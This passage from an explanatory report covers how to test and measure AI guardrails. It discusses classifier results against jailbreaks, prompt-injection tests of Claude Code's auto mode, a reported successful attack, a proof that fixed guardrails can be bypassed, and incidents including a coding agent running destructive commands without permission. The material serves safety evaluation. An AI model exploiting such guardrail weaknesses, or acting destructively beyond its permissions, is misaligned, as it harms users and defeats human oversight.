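Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is the clearest example. The company wrote a "constitution" of rules for what a model may and may not discuss about subjects such as chemical weapons. It used an AI model to generate examples of permitted and forbidden text, then trained two classifiers on them, one to screen users' messages and one to screen the model's answers. It then sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers.

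| Out of 1,000 attempts | Succeeded | Blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 860 | 140 |
| Model with classifiers | 44 | 956 |

The classifiers reduced successful attempts by about 95%, not counting any that the model would have refused by itself. With the classifiers on, the model's refusal rate for ordinary requests was 0.38 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Computing power use rose by about 24%.

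In February 2025, Anthropic ran a harder test by inviting the public to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions from a model protected by classifiers. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers stopped nearly everyone from getting through all eight, but a company worried about a universal jailbreak appearing online could not have relied on them alone.

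Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), addresses one weakness of response-level scoring. The earlier output classifier evaluated the model's answer by itself, so an attacker could exploit answers that seemed harmless out of context. The new classifier evaluates the answer together with the preceding conversation. To save compute, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and that red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in over 1,700 hours of testing.

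Anthropic designed, tested and reported on its own safeguard in both cases, and it has an interest in good results. The public challenge is more convincing than the automated tests because outsiders had a reason to win and some did.

These results don't conflict with GAO's, even though Claude was one of the four platforms. Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to screen for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but GAO asked about conventional explosives and the electrical grid. A safeguard that stops 95% of attempts on one subject may not screen for another. An auditor who records "classifier enabled" should also record which subjects the classifier covers.

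## How to design a test of a guardrail

To find out how well its filter detects harmful content, a company has to run an effectiveness test, which means sending the working filter harmful and harmless cases and counting what it stops. The closest thing to an official procedure is *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that recommends five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work well enough, makes a plan for testing them again, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The paper comes with a template for developers to work through.

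The main official guidance from 2026 doesn't replace these steps. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated tests of what models can do and expressly excludes safeguard testing. In January, NIST sought comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which is also about automated benchmarks. Much of the advice in both applies to any test, including a test of a filter.

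A formal standard for safeguards may be some way off. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards are effective. In October 2026, AISI announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it would work with developers on voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards.

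### Naming the harm and who might cause it

AISI suggests turning a rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. If the health chatbot's terms of use forbid questions about methods of self-harm, the requirement might be that the chatbot never tells a user how much of a medicine is fatal. That requirement is much easier to test than a promise to "protect vulnerable users".

The requirement should also specify which people the company is worried about. For the health chatbot, that is mainly a distressed person with no technical skill who might spend half an hour rewording a question. Testing against that person takes different testers and far less money than testing against a criminal who can automate thousands of attempts. In their example, Clymer and colleagues specify a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

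The international network advises testers to define exactly what they are measuring and to measure each part of it separately. Suppose a filter catches 891 of 900 requests about self-harm and 59 of 100 about drug misuse. It catches 95% of the requests overall but misses 41% of those about drug misuse.

### Setting a pass mark

The company should choose its pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who hoped for 95% and got 91% can easily settle on a pass mark of 90%. It should also write down what it will do if the filter fails the test. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer doesn't release a system whose estimated risk is above the limit.

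The pass mark should include a maximum false positive rate as well as a minimum detection rate. Even a maximum that sounds strict may allow far more false positives than correct detections. Suppose the pass mark is 95% detection with 1% false positives, and 1 message in 10,000 is harmful. In a million messages, a filter that just passes would flag 95 of the 100 harmful messages and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

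Share of alerts that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At one minute per alert, a reviewer would need about 168 hours, or a month of full-time work, to check them all and find the 95 real ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

A test can easily hide this problem if harmful messages make up a much larger share of its cases than of live traffic. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, the same filter would give 95 correct alerts and one false one, so 99% of its alerts would be correct. Testers should therefore report the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately, and calculate the share of alerts that are correct using the best available estimate of how rare harmful messages are in live traffic.

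Many filters give each message a score, and the company sets the threshold above which the filter acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages and flags more harmless ones. These invented figures are for a million messages, 100 of them harmful:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 |
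| Middle | 95% | 1% | 5 | 9,999 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 49,995 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more harmful messages and flags about 600 more harmless ones for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 4 more and flags about 10,000 more harmless ones for each. Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm misses and false alarms cause. A false alarm on a health chatbot can cause harm because a parent who can't find out the safe dose may guess it.

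The company can make false alarms less harmful, without a better classifier, by changing what happens to flagged messages. If the chatbot replies with a helpline number and the medicine's printed safety advice instead of just refusing, the worried parent still gets some help. The company can then accept more false alarms and lower the threshold.

AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), from a podcast for software testers, recommends trying a new filter on safe, borderline and risky conversations while it is still in logging mode. The company should choose the threshold using one set of cases and measure the result on another, because a threshold tuned to one set usually does a little worse on new cases.

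### Choosing the cases

The measured detection rate depends heavily on which harmful cases the testers choose. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. In actual use, the classifier misses 17% of the actions it should block and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports miss rates of 11% for dangerous commands in an experiment and 7% for a set of deliberate attacks.

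These figures don't contradict each other, because the cases were different and Anthropic had changed the classifier in the meantime. Ji and colleagues, who ran the first independent evaluation, used another kind of case, tasks that deliberately left it unclear what the user had authorised. A customer who asks for a filter's detection rate should expect to be told which cases it refers to.

Past conversations, with identifying details removed, are probably the best source of harmful cases for the health chatbot. Clinicians can add wordings that nobody has tried yet. The testers should run every case both with and without the filter, to see which ones the model refuses by itself.

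The harmless cases should include both ordinary messages and near misses, such as the parent's question about a safe dose, and the testers should report the false-positive rate for each group separately. Suppose the filter blocks 0.1% of ordinary messages and 10% of near misses, and near misses make up 1% of traffic. The overall false-positive rate is then only about 0.2%, so reporting that figure alone would hide the much higher rate among near misses.

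Secret test cases are better than public ones because a developer may have trained its model or filter on a public benchmark, deliberately or not. The international network advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private for this reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme is starting with models that handle images as well as text, not with guardrails, but a company testing a filter can also keep its cases secret.

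### Running the test on the whole system

Testers should send the test cases through the product that people use, or an exact copy of it. Testing the classifier alone would measure its detection rate but miss gaps in coverage and enforcement. GovAI recommends a separate result for each major deployment, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms.

A test with one safe message and one bad message isn't enough either. For products that send messages through a separate safety gateway, AI in Testing Daily recommends trying to reach the model without going through the gateway, because a background task may still have permission to do so. It also recommends triggering a blocked question, a blocked answer and a forbidden tool action in a single conversation.

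Account bans make the test harder to run, because the product may lock the testers out before they finish. Clymer and colleagues propose switching off bans during the main test and having a second team measure how hard it is to get a new account. That measurement gives the time to add for each ban the testers would have received.

### Checking the graders

Someone then has to decide which answers were harmful. Clymer and colleagues propose scoring each answer from 0, if it doesn't help at all, to 1, if it helps as much as the answer the model would give without safeguards. This scale handles partial answers better than a yes-or-no grade.

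Most testers with thousands of answers to grade will use another AI model to do it, and its mistakes can badly distort the result. Suppose the chatbot gives 20 dangerous answers in 1,000. If the grader correctly flags 90% of the dangerous answers (18) and wrongly flags 3% of the 980 safe ones (about 29), the measured failure rate would be 4.7%, when the true rate is 2%.

The international network therefore tells evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. This can also let them correct the result:

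True rate = (reported rate − grader's false-alarm rate) / (grader's detection rate − grader's false-alarm rate)

= (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%) = 2%

The correction is only as accurate as the human grades. If two clinicians disagree about a tenth of the answers, the company needs to define a dangerous answer more clearly before it tries to improve the grader.

Some tests can be scored without judgement. *CodeIPI*, a test of whether coding agents obey instructions hidden in their files, plants fake secrets on the computer the agent uses, so testers can search the agent's output for those exact secrets. A search like this would not work for advice about overdoses, which requires judgement to score.

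### What zero failures can show

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a guardrail handles n test cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 cases without a failure, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and a single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n.

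The formula is rough for very small tests, but the exact calculation also leaves wide uncertainty. *CodeIPI* has 35 attacks and only 10 harmless cases, and its evaluation report records no false positives for any model. By the exact calculation, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

The number of cases isn't always obvious. For its August 2026 announcement that automatic mode would become the default, Anthropic commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in automatic mode. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. If each run counts as a case, the upper bound for each model is 3 / 720, or about 0.4%. If each scenario counts as a case, it is 3 / 72, or about 4%.

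Whether to use the 0.4% or the 4% depends on what the reader wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 guide to the statistics of AI benchmarks, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The 0.4% measures the first, so if Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios again, few attempts would succeed. A company that wants to know about other, similar scenarios should rely on the 4%, because ten runs of one scenario may provide little more information than one run.

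The true bound for similar scenarios lies somewhere between the two figures. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is:

Effective cases = 720 / (1 + 9 × correlation between runs of the same scenario)

A correlation of 0 between runs of the same scenario gives 720 independent cases, and a correlation of 1 gives 72. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 131, which puts an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate. A test with no successes can't show which correlation is right, so the cautious upper bound is 4%. Trajectory Labs could have avoided the problem by running 720 different scenarios once each, though writing them would have taken much more work.

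Testers can also easily credit the wrong safeguard. With permission checks turned off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, there were 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none with automatic mode on. That difference could easily be due to chance. The result with automatic mode on is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but very weak evidence that the classifier adds anything. Anthropic says readers should treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, because the test left out some safeguards that come with its browser tools.

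Results with some failures need a margin of error too. If a filter catches 95 of 100 harmful cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. A company that requires a 95% catch rate could not be confident that the filter meets it.

### Fixed cases and testers who adapt

The Trajectory Labs scenarios were a fixed set. The attacks had been through a round of tuning against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but they did not change in response to the models in the test. Fixed sets are easy to rerun, and they are the best way to compare two filters or two versions of one filter because every product faces the same cases.

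A real user who gets a refusal can try something else. To imitate this, testers need to choose each message based on the last response, as GAO's investigators did. Adaptive testing usually finds failures that fixed sets of prompts miss. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a security researcher's report of an attack on automatic mode that worked 80% of the time.

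A weakness of adaptive tests is that their results depend on the testers. A motivated tester may need only an afternoon to break a filter that bored contractors couldn't break in a week. The 3 / n bound also doesn't apply, because the tries aren't independent draws from a fixed population. A report on an adaptive test should therefore give the number of testers, their skills, how long they spent and what they stood to gain. Clymer and colleagues also want a separate curve for each tester, showing how many harmful requests the tester had got answered after each hour of work.

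For the health chatbot, it would be sensible to have a script run a fixed set of several hundred cases after every change, and to have clinicians and a couple of experienced testers spend a few days a year trying to get dangerous answers with any wording they like. The prompts that succeed can then go into the fixed set.

### Retesting after changes

AISI recommends reassessing safeguards regularly because new ways around them appear after a product's release. The company should also retest whenever it changes the model, the filter, the threshold or the tools. Some tests should run on a schedule, because a supplier may update a classifier without changing the customer's settings.

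Clymer and colleagues base the schedule on how long repairs take. In their example, the developer needs up to a month to fix a serious weakness, so it must forecast the risk a month ahead and act before the forecast crosses the limit. The testers keep looking for weaknesses throughout, including on social media and black markets.

A retest needs cases that the engineers haven't seen, because the engineers may have fixed only the failures they were shown. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked Anthropic's automatic mode and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old one had missed.

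The improved classifier also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old version had caught. A retest that covered only earlier failures would not have found these misses. The harmless cases need rerunning too, because a classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but gives no false-positive rate for the improved classifier.

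### What NIST proved about fixed guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists, that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every possible attack. The proof extends a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to AI systems. Vassilev released it as a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, in 2025 and published the final version in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

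The theorem concerns a "checker", Vassilev's general term for a guardrail. A checker C takes a statement T and a possible proof p, and returns 1 if and only if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The company has a policy, Π, that makes some prompts unacceptable. The main theorem is:

For any checker C_Π, there is a true statement T_Π such that C_Π(T_Π, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

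No guardrail can verify every truth related to the unacceptable prompts. Vassilev proves this first for an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length, then for real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text.

The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement must be true of some of these prompts. If the checker could verify it for at least one, somebody could write a program that goes through all the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs in order, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. That program would need only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. For a large enough n, it would be shorter than n bits, yet it would output a prompt that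 no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so when n is that large, the checker can't verify the statement for any unacceptable prompt.

NIST's plain-language version of the theorem, that some prompt will always get past the guardrails, goes a little further than the theorem itself. The proof is about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, whereas a filter has to decide whether a prompt is harmful, and Vassilev doesn't separately prove the step from one to the other. NIST's version also doesn't hold for a filter that blocks every message, but every useful guardrail lets some through. Few people who test guardrails would doubt the practical conclusion anyway.

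The theorem doesn't establish how often a guardrail fails. It applies equally to a filter that misses half of all harmful requests and to one that misses a single string of characters that nobody will ever type. There are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages using only lower-case letters and spaces, so a filter could fail on an enormous number of them and still stop every harmful message the company ever receives. To find out how often a filter fails in practice, somebody has to test it on messages like the ones people actually send.

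The theorem also doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a message that works, and Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show how to construct one.

Guardrails are therefore still worth using despite the theorem, and one product may still be safer than another. NIST concludes that companies should treat security as ongoing work. It recommends that they constantly search for new attacks, regularly update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

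### Cheap additions to a configuration check

A full test takes weeks, and a small company may manage only one a year. An auditor can add three much quicker tests to an ordinary configuration check.

One way to test a guardrail is to send harmless, marked test inputs through the live product. Antivirus users have long done something similar with EICAR, a harmless file that scanners treat as a virus. For a health chatbot, a script could ask every night how many tablets of an invented medicine would kill an adult. No answer could help anyone overdose, because the medicine doesn't exist, but a working filter should still block the question. The invented name also marks the message, so staff can find it in the logs and leave it out of their statistics.

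This script would catch several faults that reading the settings can miss, including an application that overrides the guardrail in its own requests. It could also check that the expected log entry and alert appear. On four deployments, it would send 1,460 messages a year. These would cost very little, though an engineer would need time to set up the script. The company has to make sure that the messages don't get the test account banned or send a reviewer looking for a person in danger.

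The test gives almost no information about the detection rate, because a filter that recognises one blunt question may miss every indirect one. The test can also pass when the classifier is broken, if somebody has added the invented name to a list of banned words. Changing the name from time to time prevents this.

The second addition is to check what happens when the filter is down. AI in Testing Daily recommends simulating a timeout or server error mid-conversation, then confirming that the application stops safely, logs the failure and doesn't send an unscreened answer. An engineer can do this in an afternoon on a test copy, if the copy handles errors the way the live product does.

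If the chatbot stops whenever its filter fails, and the filter works 99.9% of the time, the chatbot will be unavailable for about 43 minutes a month. A suicidal user who writes during those minutes should see a helpline number, not an error message. If the chatbot instead lets messages through when the filter fails, about 1 in 1,000 would ordinarily go unscreened. But if a user can make the filter time out, for example by sending an extremely long message, anyone who discovers this can switch the filter off at will.

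The third is a surprise test of the people involved. Many companies rely on a person to approve an AI agent's riskier actions, and an auditor can confirm that the approval setting is on. Anthropic tested how well such approval works with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

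Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while automatic mode blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for automatic mode, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. Still, every session would have passed a check that human approval was switched on.

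The health chatbot company could test the staff who review flagged conversations in the same way, by adding an invented conversation to the queue and timing the response. The main drawback is that staff may resent the test or start to assume that real alerts are drills, so managers should tell them in advance that occasional tests will happen, but not when. There will also be few tests, so even if staff responded correctly to all four surprise tests in a year, they could still be missing about half of all real alerts.

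## Measuring the effect of safeguards on harm in the world

Suppose the health chatbot's filter blocks 950 of 1,000 dangerous questions in a careful test. The company still doesn't know how many people the filter protects. Of 1,000 real users who ask such questions, perhaps 20 would use the answer to hurt themselves. Those 20 will probably try harder than the others, so the filter might keep the answer from only 12, and 4 of those 12 might then find it with a search engine. In this invented example, the filter blocks 95% of the test questions but prevents 8 of 20 injuries, or 40%.

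A test score is therefore only a proxy for harm prevented. The test cases may not resemble what real users send, blocked users may go elsewhere, and many people who ask a dangerous question are curious and would not have hurt anyone. The score can also understate the harm prevented. Professional testers are usually more skilled at getting past safeguards than a distressed teenager, and a blocked user who sees a helpline number may call it, which a test of the filter would not record.

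A proxy is much more useful once someone has checked it against outcomes, as car safety researchers have done. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, rates systems that brake automatically to avoid a collision. Mueller reports in *Advanced driver assistance* that cars with better-rated systems show larger falls in insurance claims. To check a guardrail test the same way, a researcher would have to compare harm between companies whose filters scored well and companies whose filters scored badly.

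### AI features that passed tests and then failed

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed businesses several times in 2026 about AI features that passed internal tests and later failed. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026), published on the site, reports that roughly 42% to 52% of firms that test before release had at least one such failure in the past 12 months.

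The individual surveys vary more than that range suggests. In June, half of organisations reported a failure that reached customers, and a quarter reported more than one, according to a repost in Machine Learning Times. In August, the figure was 61%, according to Plumb (2026) in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. In October, 42% reported failures that testing had missed, and about half of those reached customers.

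If that means half of the firms, only about 21% had a customer-facing failure, a third of the August figure. Both surveys covered the previous 12 months, so they mostly overlapped, and firms' records can't have improved that much in two months. The surveys probably reached different kinds of firms or worded the question differently. August's 140 respondents were self-selected readers and panel members. Even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

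The surveys are also a poor guide to how well testing works, because they count firms instead of features. If a firm releases 20 features a year and each has a 3.5% chance of failing after passing its tests, the firm has a 51% chance of at least one failure, even though its tests may catch most problems. Customer-facing failures also include ones that may hurt nobody, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong delivery date.

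One comparison in the October survey does involve a safeguard, human review. Kota reports that the 24% of respondents who let AI agents change live systems without it had far more failures that testing missed. Human review may have prevented some failures at the other firms, but firms that skip it may also run more agents and release changes more often.

### What incident records leave out

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases from news stories and other reports. They show what can go wrong, but the cases vary widely in seriousness. The AI Incident Database includes a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and a coding agent that ran destructive commands without permission. Some published cases have no known victim. For example, security researchers showed that Slack's AI assistant could be tricked into leaking private information, but Slack fixed the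 fault and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it to reach customers' data.

These databases count reports but don't record how many people used the product or how often. If reports about health chatbots double in a year when their use triples, the risk per user has fallen by a third. Entries also rarely record which safeguards were on, so a researcher can't tell whether a filter missed the harmful message, only logged it, or wasn't there.

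Counts of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to the amount of harm. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, cites figures from the main US reporting hotline. The hotline received 7,000 reports related to such material in 2023 and 2024 together, and more than 440,000 in the first half of 2025, about 250 times as many per month. Abuse may have risen steeply, but companies may also have started to look harder or to report more kinds of material.

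Surveys of victims avoid part of this problem because they start from a known number of people. Kale and colleagues cite one in which 1 in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of fake nude images. Repeating such a survey could show whether the harm is becoming more common. But most victims won't know which app made the image, so researchers can't use the survey to link the harm to a safeguard.

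### Judging 52 incidents after the fact

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, collected 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged whether layers of safeguards around the model, such as permission checks, output filters and sandboxes, would have helped. They classed 40 (77%) as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. The remaining incident involved CICERO, Meta's AI for the board game Diplomacy, and they attributed it mainly to the system's own goals.

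The 77% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, because Ng and colleagues asked whether a functional layer could have stopped each incident, and real safeguards often fail. A permission check that asks a person to approve dangerous commands would appear to prevent many accidents with coding agents, but most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject a dangerous command.

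Hindsight also makes accidents look easier to prevent. Anyone can write a rule against deleting databases after an agent has deleted one, but the engineers had to choose their rules without knowing which accident would happen. The survey contains only failures, so it has no comparison group of similar systems that avoided an incident.

Ng and colleagues argue in the same paper that developers should rely more on such layers, so they had a reason to find them useful. They acknowledge that the survey is evidence of a recurring pattern, not causal proof for each incident. The survey is a reasonable way to decide which safeguards to test first. The judgements would be more convincing if the judges had specified the safeguards first, then applied them to a mix of incidents and ordinary sessions without knowing which were which.

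### Emergency braking and crash records

Automatic emergency braking is an example of a safeguard with good outcome data. The system detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. In the US, carmakers and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, share data through a partnership called PARTS, which the research organisation MITRE runs as an independent third party. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) found that cars with emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than cars without it.

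Nine carmakers supplied records of which safety features they had built into 98 million vehicles, and sixteen states supplied police reports on 21.2 million crashes. MITRE matched the two sets of records by vehicle identification number, which identified the safety features of 7.7 million vehicles in crashes. Of these, 2.1 million were in the types of crash that the features should prevent.

The researchers did not know how far each car had been driven. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates exposure from a type of crash that the feature should not affect. For emergency braking, they counted how often another vehicle ran into the back of the car:

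Reduction = 1 − (A / B) / (C / D)

Here A is the number of equipped cars that hit the vehicle in front, and B is the number of equipped cars that another vehicle hit from behind. C and D are the same counts for cars without the system. Suppose A is 500, B is 1,000, and C and D are both 2,000. The reduction is 1 − 0.5 / 1, or 50%. If people drove the equipped cars twice as far, A and B would both double and the reduction would still be 50%. The real analysis also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather and speed limit.

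The method would fail if emergency braking changed how often cars get hit from behind. It might, because a car that brakes suddenly can surprise the driver following it. MITRE (2025) checked this with mileage data and found that equipped cars were hit from behind at the same rate or less often, so emergency braking doesn't seem to cause more of these collisions.

A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), separated crashes by severity:

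| Rear-end crashes | Reduction with emergency braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| With moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| With serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

IIHS had reached almost the same answer years earlier. An update to *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) gives reductions of 50% for all rear-end crashes and 56% for those with injuries. This agreement is reassuring because carmakers and insurers used different data and have different interests. Neither group is neutral, though, since carmakers want their technology to look effective and insurers want fewer claims.

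The carmakers' records show only whether a car left the factory with the system, much like a configuration check that confirms a guardrail exists but not that it is on. That matters little here because drivers rarely switch emergency braking off. Mueller cites 2023 observations of over 2,000 vehicles at dealerships, 93% of which had it on. If 93% of equipped cars had it on and accounted for the entire 49% reduction, the reduction for those cars would be about 53%. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness*, a summary of the main study, says future work will try to establish whether features were on when the crash happened.

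The presence of other car safeguards predicts a much smaller reduction in crashes. IIHS found that collision warnings without automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by only 27%, because the driver still has to react. PARTS found that emergency braking for pedestrians reduced the relevant crashes by about 9%. Lane departure warnings had no significant effect on crashes in which the car left the road, while systems that also steered the car back reduced these crashes by 5%.

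### The weaker case for partial driving automation

Partial driving automation steers the car within its lane and controls its speed while the driver supervises. IIHS (2024) describes research on 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues that at first seemed to show a large benefit. Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those that also had Nissan's partial automation had 62% fewer.

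*Convenience or safety system?* (2024), by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, then compared crashes on different kinds of road. Drivers mostly use partial automation on fast roads with limited access. If it prevented crashes, the difference in crash rates should have been largest on those roads, but it was just as large on slower roads, where drivers had little reason to use it. Something else about the cars or their drivers must have produced at least part of the difference. Better headlights are one possible cause, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones and the difference was largest in the dark.

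As in the check on ransom payments, researchers could see whether companies with a self-harm filter also leak fewer appointment records.

The Rogue research also shows that the measured effect of a safeguard depends heavily on the outcome chosen. Emergency braking reduced the cars' police-reported rear-end crashes by 49%, but insurance claims for damage to other vehicles by only 8%, because those claims include many kinds of collision the system can't prevent. Similarly, a researcher who judged a self-harm filter by all complaints about the chatbot would find almost no effect, even if the filter worked well.

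The cars in these studies are old, so newer partial automation may do better. But Mueller reports that IIHS still has no evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those the accompanying crash avoidance features prevent.

### Where blocked users can go

Blocking a request may not prevent harm, because people who want forbidden content from an AI system can often get it elsewhere. The Canadian audit found large differences between chatbots, so a user refused by the strictest one could try another.

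Some users can avoid company safeguards. Kale and colleagues describe offenders who download openly available image models and retrain them on their own computers, where no provider can screen requests. A better filter on a commercial image generator can't stop these offenders, and might lead others to switch to open models.

This evidence shows that other routes exist, but not how many blocked users take them. Some probably give up, particularly if they acted on impulse or don't know how to install a model. A company can't tell from its own logs which users gave up and which switched to a competitor, because both stop sending messages. If a filter halves the harm linked to a chatbot, but half of the people it stopped come to the same harm by another route, the filter prevents only a quarter of that harm. To measure displacement, researchers have to count harm wherever it happens, not only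 on the product that changed.

### Study designs for AI safeguards

A company introducing a filter could switch it on for different groups of users in random order and compare them with the groups still waiting. Random order keeps the company from choosing the safest users first, which would skew the comparison. But most rollouts are too quick for this to work with rare harms. Suppose a company has 10 million users in ten equal groups and switches the filter on for one more group each week. If the harm normally affects 1 in 100,000 users a year and the filter halves that rate, there would be about 9 cases without the filter and 5 with it over the ten weeks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

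A slower rollout would produce more data but leave people unprotected for longer. That is hard to justify if the company already has good reason to think the filter works, but easier to justify if the company couldn't have protected everyone at once, for example because it lacked computing power. Either way, somebody independent should watch the results and be able to end the study early.

If the company can't decide between a strict filter threshold and a slightly looser one, it could also randomly assign users to one or the other and compare what happens to them. Everyone would have a filter, and the two settings would treat only borderline messages differently. The company shouldn't randomise its response to a plain request for a lethal dose, so this design can't measure the filter's effect on the most dangerous messages. Alternatively, the company could leave the threshold unchanged and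 compare users whose messages scored just above it with those whose messages scored just below, since the two groups should be very similar.

In both designs, the company has to learn what happened to people after they closed the chat. It could ask them or link their accounts to medical records, which requires consent. A person in crisis may be unable to give it, and those who refuse may be the people at greatest risk.

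Researchers can avoid withholding protection by comparing similar companies that use different safeguards. The comparison is most convincing when someone other than the companies chose the safeguards, such as a cloud provider that changes the default filter for every customer on the same day. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences, with companies on another cloud as the comparison group. The main ethical risk is that publishing a list of companies with weak filters would help attackers choose targets. PARTS handles a similar problem by requiring at least three carmakers in each vehicle category it reports on, so nobody can identify a single company's results.

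Finally, investigators can start from the harm and trace it back to the models involved. Some AI companies mark the images their models produce, with either a hidden watermark or metadata in the standard C2PA format. Kale and colleagues point out that such marks can show which models are producing abusive material. A researcher could then see whether a model's share of that material fell after the company improved its filter. If the total amount of abusive material didn't fall too, displacement to other models would be a likely explanation.

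Offenders can strip metadata, and some open models never mark their output, so tracing will find mainly material from careful companies. Marks that identified the user as well as the model would threaten the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong. US developers may not legally generate child abuse material, even to test a safeguard. In general, only hotlines and law enforcement may hold it, so they would have to take part in any study of it.

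Text is harder to trace, but investigators can ask people where they got it. For example, a poison centre could ask callers whether a chatbot had advised them, and which one. The answers would be incomplete, and staff would have to put treatment first, but collecting them would not require removing anyone's safeguards.

### How many users a study needs

The biggest practical obstacle is that serious harm is rare. For a study that compares two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

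n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the safeguard and p₂ is the risk with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a safeguard with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of studies. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that the study detects a real effect of this size.

Suppose a harm strikes 1 in 100,000 users a year and the safeguard halves it. Then p₁ is 0.00001, p₂ is 0.000005, and:

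n = 7.84 × 0.000015 / 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million

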